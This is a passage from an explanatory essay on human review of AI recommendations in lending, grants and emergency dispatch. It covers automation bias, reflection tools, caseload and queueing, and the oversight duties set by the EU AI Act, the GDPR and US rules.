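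An employee who follows the software's advice may simply trust it more than herself, and her action then fits her beliefs. But if she keeps finding errors and never trusts it less, Jovchevski and colleagues doubt that she is still using her ability to revise her beliefs. They also blame employers, because staff who have to write a long justification whenever they disagree with the software may stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide.

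Organisations keep a person in high-stakes decisions so that somebody can justify each decision with reasons about the case. Someone who says only that the system is usually right has given a reason to trust it, but hasn't addressed the evidence about a particular patient's lung.

One objection is that the patient would rather have a correct diagnosis than an independent-minded radiologist. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks they can't verify. Their argument then applies to cases in which the reviewer has specific evidence against the advice. If that evidence is good, she already has reason to resist for the sake of accuracy, but if it is only a hunch, resisting may harm the patient. The argument therefore seems to explain what a reviewer owes the people affected better than it justifies more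 overrides.

One proposal is software that questions its user. A "Reflection Machine" might ask a loan officer assessing a bakery what is unusual about the business, or what else could explain a fall in its takings. A "defeater" points out a possible flaw in the recommendation. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data, for example by noting that the bank statements stop in March. A rebutting defeater presents evidence for the opposite conclusion, such as ten years of punctual repayments.

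Jovchevski and colleagues did not test either tool. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues. *First Impressions* reports that they found that explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes. In the loan experiment, too, the useful overrides came from evaluators who noticed that the algorithm's reasons contradicted its recommendation.

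Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that compulsory questions can turn into box-ticking. An officer who has answered "what else could explain this?" 300 times probably gives the same answer each time. They also acknowledge that too many defeaters could overload people or lead them to ignore the warnings.

### Time and caseload

More demanding review takes time, and in an emergency lost time is itself a harm. It also delays everyone waiting behind the case under review. Suppose one nurse phones back patients who need advice. Ten patients an hour join the queue at random times, and each case takes her five minutes on average. In a standard queueing model, patients wait an average of 25 minutes for her call. If a compulsory question adds 30 seconds to each case, the average wait rises to about an hour. If it adds a full minute, patients join as fast as she can call them and the queue keeps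 growing.

Jovchevski and colleagues agree that using their tools takes at least a little spare time, and suggest that people reflect at stages when they have that time. An ambulance service could test its software on old calls, agree in advance when dispatchers should ignore it, and review a sample of decisions the next day.

When the work isn't urgent, an employer can limit the number of cases each person reviews. Halving the caseload means twice as many reviewers or half as many reviews. Rushed pathologists relied only slightly more on the AI than unhurried ones, so extra time may achieve little unless reviewers also have something to check.

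### One committee, 500 applications and 50 grants

Suppose a foundation receives 500 applications, can fund 50 and has software that ranks them all. Its five committee members can each spend 25 hours reading, and a careful reading takes half an hour. Reading every application once would take 250 hours, twice the time they have, but they could read 125 applications twice.

The committee should concentrate on applications near the cut-off and sample the rest. It could read all 75 applications ranked from 26th to 100th, ten chosen at random from the top 25 and 40 chosen at random from the bottom 400. The random samples matter because the software can make mistakes even where its ranking seems clear. If two of the 40 deserve a grant, there may be about 20 such applications in the bottom 400, though the true number could plausibly be from two to nearly 70. That would give the committee a good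 reason to read more of the bottom 400.

| Step | What happens | What the committee records |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ranking | Members agree on criteria and a limit of ten readings a day | The criteria and the hours each member spends |
| Choosing files | The secretary draws the 125 applications and tells members the rough mix | Each application's rank, the software's confidence and why she chose it |
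| First reading | Two members score each application without seeing its rank or each other's score | Both scores |
| Seeing the advice | The software shows the rank, the passages behind it and the best evidence against it, and flags places near the cut-off | What each member saw |
| Second score | Members keep or change their scores | Every change and the reason for it |
| Planted errors | The secretary mixes in ten old applications, some with false ranks, and removes them before the meeting | How often members reject false ranks and true ones |
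| Final meeting | Anyone who adds a project must name the one it replaces | Both projects, the reason and whether each applicant is new to the foundation |

Two members score each application independently, which provides the second opinion, so the foundation doesn't need another AI. The ten planted files add about two hours of reading for each member. Ten files are too few to grade individual members, but the results would become useful over several rounds.

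The committee can use the first scores to calculate what *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* calls the switch fraction, which is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's. A high fraction isn't necessarily bad, so the committee also needs to know which changes were right. The record of who gained and lost would show whether the committee's overrides keep replacing newcomers with familiar names.

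It is harder to learn whether the overrides produce better projects, because a rejected project has no results. Suppose the committee wants to swap 12 of the software's choices for its own. For each swap, it could toss a coin to decide which of the two projects to fund, then compare the two groups' results a few years later. It should exempt clear mistakes, such as an ineligible applicant, and record them separately. The drawback is that about half of the remaining swaps won't happen, even if the committee was right about them.

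A single foundation would learn slowly this way. If 60 per cent of the committee's choices succeeded and 40 per cent of the software's did, the foundation would need about 100 funded projects of each kind to detect the difference reliably. At 12 swaps a round, that would take almost 17 rounds. Several foundations could detect it sooner by pooling their records.

A quicker check is to have outside readers compare the two applications in each swap without knowing which one the committee preferred. It is encouraging if they favour the committee's choice in nine of the 12 swaps, although random choices would match the committee's at least that often about 7 per cent of the time. The outside readers may also share the committee's tastes and so approve of the same mistakes.

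## What does the law require of the person who decides?

EU and American law put few duties directly on the loan officer or dispatcher who receives AI advice. Most fall on the company that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it, and both must make it possible for that person to disagree with the advice. The EU has the more detailed rules. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that a machine makes by itself.

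### Which systems the AI Act covers

The Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. These are either safety parts of regulated products, such as medical devices, or systems with a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas. According to *Essential Services Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the list includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits, classify emergency calls, prioritise ambulances or triage emergency patients.

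The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the list. They are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission took comments on them until 23 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*

Suppose the bakery and its bank are in the EU. If the owner trades under her own name, software that judges her from her personal accounts and credit record is high-risk. If she borrows through a company, the European Commission would not count a system built only for company loans as high-risk, even if the bank also assesses her because she is backing the loan. The oven, the officer and the 9 per cent figure could be the same in both cases. But if the bank buys one system for both kinds of borrower, that system is high-risk because it is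 intended to assess people.

| What the AI advises on | On the high-risk list? |
|---|---|
| A loan to a person, including a sole trader | Yes, if the system evaluates personal data |
| A loan to a company | No, under the draft guidelines |
| Eligibility for essential public benefits | Yes |
| A foundation's grants to organisations | No |
| Which emergency call gets the next ambulance | Yes |
| How to divide generators between districts | Apparently not |
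| How to divide processors between projects | No, unless the system is a safety component |

No listed use covers the allocation of computing power as such. The closest is AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure. The Act's recitals give the example of a system controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. A system that stops jobs to keep a data centre from overheating might also qualify. Software that decides which research team gets 300 nodes does not serve a safety function, and neither does a chatbot that advises an AI company's managers on next quarter's processors. The list is exhaustive, so the Commission would have to amend it to add anything else.

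Chatbots are harder to classify because an official can use one for almost anything. Under the European Commission's draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude the listed uses. An organisation that puts another system to a listed use can also take on the provider's duties. So if a welfare office's staff asked a chatbot which claimants to refuse, much as DOGE asked ChatGPT about grants, the office might have to design the human oversight as well as carry it out.

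### The exemption for minor tasks

A supplier might argue that its software only advises and a person decides. Article 6(3), which the European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out, does exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, the system must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
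- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment.

Under the European Commission's interpretation, systems that only make recommendations will seldom qualify for the exemption from the high-risk category. A supplier can't escape that category just by requiring a person to sign. Preparing for an assessment covers supplying general background, such as references to the relevant law, but not "a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case". Scoring or ranking goes beyond a narrow procedural task. The bakery owner's credit model also fails to qualify because the exemption never covers profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate things such as someone's finances, health or reliability.

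This leaves mostly clerical work, such as sorting applications into fixed folders, finding duplicates and returning incomplete forms. A supplier can't avoid the rules by splitting its product into modules, because modules count as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision on a listed use.

Software that summarises files is a harder case because what it leaves out can determine a decision, even though it recommends nothing. Under the draft, software that hides documents or labels them "useful" or "less useful" does not count as performing a narrow procedural task. A summariser filters information within a document in a similar way, so it seems safer to treat it as high-risk if officials rely on it to judge individual cases.

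Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the exemption for systems that check completed human work. Such a system may influence decisions even when its supplier doesn't intend it to, because people over-rely on it. The supplier also judges whether the system qualifies before any authority looks at it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that suppliers should have to consider the safeguards against automation bias before claiming the exemption. The Commission's draft calls for a "meaningful and comprehensive" human review, but gives no test for whether reviewers carry one out.

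### When the rules start

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the National Law Review reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties will apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

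According to the European Commission, older systems will come under the rules only if their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs stay the same. A public ambulance service would therefore have to make an old dispatch tool comply by that date, while a private bank might keep using an unchanged credit model for much longer. Whether the bank has to comply could depend on whether fitting the model to each year's new loans counts as a significant change.

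### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them (European Commission, *Article 14*, as amended to July 2026). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision. Laux and Ruschemeier believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they find little in its drafting history to explain why it names only this one.

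The article does not require the loan officer to open the file or phone the owner. The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The Act does not require this second check for decisions about loans or ambulances.

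Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A bank that allows ninety seconds for each file could argue that its officers are competent, trained and authorised to override the system, but an applicant's lawyer could reply that support includes enough time. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the two articles belong together, so a deployer must also make its staff aware of automation bias to the extent that it controls the causes.

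### A score that counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

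In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder for lenders to argue that Article 22 does not apply because an employee signs each refusal. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders estimates of how likely people are to repay. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score, and the applicant wanted to know how the agency had calculated it. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender might be unable to explain it because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

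Suppose banks in Bremen and Graz buy the same score from an agency, and each receives 100 applications from sole traders whose estimated risk is above its 7 per cent limit. The bakery owner's score is 9 per cent at both banks. The Bremen officer refuses 98 of the applications, usually within seconds, and needs his manager's permission to approve one. The Graz officer reads the accounts, phones the applicants and approves 30.

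In Bremen, the score probably counts as an automated decision under Article 22, so it is lawful only if one of the article's exceptions applies. If that exception is the contract or the owner's consent, she can ask for a person to reconsider the decision and tell that person about the roadworks. In Graz, a refusal would probably be the officer's own decision, so Article 22 would not apply, but the owner has already had a chance to explain.

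This test measures how much the score influenced the decision, not how good the decision was. The court set no percentage, though it relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. If the Bremen officer had read every file carefully and agreed with the score 98 times, a court that saw only the refusal rate might still conclude that the score had determined the outcomes. If the Graz officer had chosen his 30 approvals by drawing lots, he would still look independent. A bank that wants to avoid Article 22 therefore has some reason to encourage overrides whether or not they are right.

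Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a bank could comply with the AI Act's rules on oversight (Articles 14 and 26) and still make automated decisions under the GDPR, because the court looks at the whole process of granting a loan. They also think SCHUFA's own system probably falls outside the AI Act because it doesn't meet the Act's definition of AI.

### American rules

The United States has no general federal law like either of these. On 3 April 2025, the same week that DOGE cancelled the humanities grants, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. The memorandum classed AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects, even if a person oversees that decision. It gave agencies a year to introduce safeguards for these systems, including testing before use, impact assessments, operator training,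 human oversight and a way to appeal.

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another regulator issued guidance for banks that called for "effective challenge" of models, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. They might question the 7 per cent limit or the data behind it, which a loan officer reviewing a single file can't do.

California's privacy regulator defined human involvement more exactly in rules it finalised in 2025. When a business uses software to make a significant decision about someone, such as whether to lend, a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Without such a person, the business must generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human reviewer. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply.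 An officer who checks every file and usually agrees with the software would be judged more fairly under this definition than by how often he rejects its advice, but someone would still have to establish that he did the checking.

### Who controls the causes of bias

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly criticize the AI Act for expressly giving the duty on automation bias to the provider, which controls only some of the causes. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions. The bank decides how many files the officer gets, how to train him and whether to blame him for an override that goes wrong. Providers may also treat the duty as a requirement to print a warning. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning isn't enough, because the Act requires effective oversight.

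A regulator would struggle to prove a breach because awareness is a state of mind. One wrong refusal doesn't show bias, since the officer may have weighed the evidence and misjudged it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine working conditions and records, such as how long the officer spent on each file.

The experts would also need to know what the right decision was, and people can disagree about that. In one example, a supplier states that its hiring software selects every group at no less than 80 per cent of the rate of the most successful group. The software picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75 per cent. This fails the supplier's own test, but selecting one more woman would have brought the ratio to 100 per cent. EU discrimination law also relies more on context than on a fixed ratio. A reviewer who accepted this result might have deferred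 to the software or might have judged the result fair.

The Act's focus on over-reliance could also lead people to reject good advice. A cautious provider might make its software display doubts about its own recommendations. Suppose this leads the loan officer to reject 60 per cent of wrong recommendations instead of 50, but also 10 per cent of right ones instead of 2. If the software is right nine times in ten, the share of correct decisions falls from 93.2 to 87 per cent. The provider could point to the extra errors he caught, while his rejections of good advice harmed the bank and its applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted some human error in order to keep people making the decisions.

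### Legitimacy and blame

The technology policy scholar Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people can't provide the oversight they require, and that requiring it anyway makes flawed algorithms look acceptable. If a welfare agency's model makes too many mistakes to run alone, requiring caseworkers to check its output gives the agency a reason to use it. If the caseworkers then catch few of the mistakes, claimants may be worse off than if the agency had been forced to defend using the model without human checks.

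Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, describes a case that fits Green's argument. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had formal authority to change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

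In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish examined who gets blamed when an automated system fails. She argued that the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system, even if that person had little control over it, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. The EDPS notes that investigators criticised both her distraction and Uber's supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not the company.

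A bank that wrongly refused hundreds of sole traders could likewise point to an officer's signature on every refusal. Elish's argument doesn't excuse every operator. The driver shares the blame because she was watching a programme when her job was to watch the road, and so does an officer who signs files unread despite having time to check them. It would be unfair to blame an officer as much if his manager allowed four seconds a file.

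### Four conditions for real oversight

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. The person must have a way to intervene, the information needed to judge the system's output, the freedom to override it without fear of punishment, and what they call "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to reducing the risks to the people affected.

Better software can give the person who decides controls and information, but that person's freedom and intentions depend heavily on the employer. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and produced debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but performance targets rewarded them for issuing more, and many processed notices without proper review.

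An experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre suggests that a human reviewer won't automatically protect applicants from an unfair system. Among 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias and others from an AI that wasn't. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The officials who used ChatGPT on the humanities grants are a more extreme case, since they could override it but wanted reasons to cancel the grants.

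An officer could meet all four conditions and still make decisions worse, so an employer also has to measure whether overrides help.

The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as if it were deciding by itself when people rely heavily on its recommendations. This wouldn't change anyone's legal duties, but it would stop an employer from counting a signature as a safeguard before checking what the signer does.

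### Proof before use

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, in which agencies must justify human oversight before they rely on it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned. A democratically accountable body would then review the agency's case and could reject it.

A bank could produce similar evidence by testing its officers on old loans with known results. If their review lowers accuracy from 90 to 86 per cent, the bank can't present it as protection against the software's errors. The bank would have to justify the software on its own record, find reviewers who do better, or not use the software. The test would still give no evidence about past applicants whom the bank refused.

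Laux and Ruschemeier also say that testing each oversight arrangement could be a "gold standard", but the cost makes them doubt that lawmakers will require it. They propose that the AI Act's technical standards refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, including research on algorithm aversion as well as automation bias. A standard could include a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. A checklist would be cheaper than testing each arrangement, but one based on experiments with online volunteers may not suit an ambulance control room.

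Article 27 of the AI Act requires a weaker form of advance review. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most types of listed high-risk system, and lenders must do the same before they first use such a system to assess people's credit. The assessment must describe the human oversight, but the article doesn't require a trial showing that the oversight works.

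Laux has also proposed designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be biased or careless, much as courts and parliaments have checks that don't depend on good intentions. His suggestions, which the EDPS sets out, include limited terms for overseers, decisions by more than one person, and a right to challenge the result in court. Organisations would also publish tests of how well their oversight performs. For the bank, this might mean moving officers between teams and letting an outside panel see their results.

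### Records and independent audit

To judge whether officers improve on the software, an auditor needs records of the advice they accepted as well as the advice they overrode. For each file, the bank could keep the recommendation, the officer's first opinion, the time he spent, what he consulted and the final decision. It shouldn't require written reasons only for overrides, because that would probably discourage good objections as well as bad ones. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which is short for lending because a borrower may not default until years later.

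The EDPS recommends regular external audits that cover staff and working conditions as well as software. One audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. That figure alone doesn't show how carefully the police checked the recommendations. The EDPS suggests that auditors look at whether people should record their own judgement before they see the system's.

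Auditors will usually have to work from a sample. They can choose more cases where an error would be serious and include enough applicants from smaller groups to reveal a pattern. But the EDPS warns that this kind of review comes after the decision, so it may be too late for the people harmed, and anyone outside the sample gets no individual check. Audits can still improve later decisions, such as where to send ambulances.

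### The case for keeping a human decision

There are reasons to keep a person in the decision even if people are poor at catching errors. An applicant can tell an officer about things the software didn't collect, such as the roadworks. A court can question a person about how they weighed the evidence. And requiring a signature gives somebody a chance to stop an obvious fault.

These are good reasons for human involvement, but they don't show that a person must sign every decision. A bank with 1,000 minutes of officer time could spend one minute on each of 1,000 refusals or twenty minutes on each of 50 appeals. An officer who hears appeals gets soft information from the people with the strongest reason to provide it, and has time to check their claims.

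However, the 50 people who appeal may not be the ones the software wrongly refused. Some sound applicants won't know they can appeal, and others will assume the bank was right. The bank would also need to examine a random sample of the other 950, or it would learn only about mistakes that someone complained about. For emergency calls, an appeal would come too late, so a dispatcher has to be able to change the software's recommendation while the caller is still waiting.
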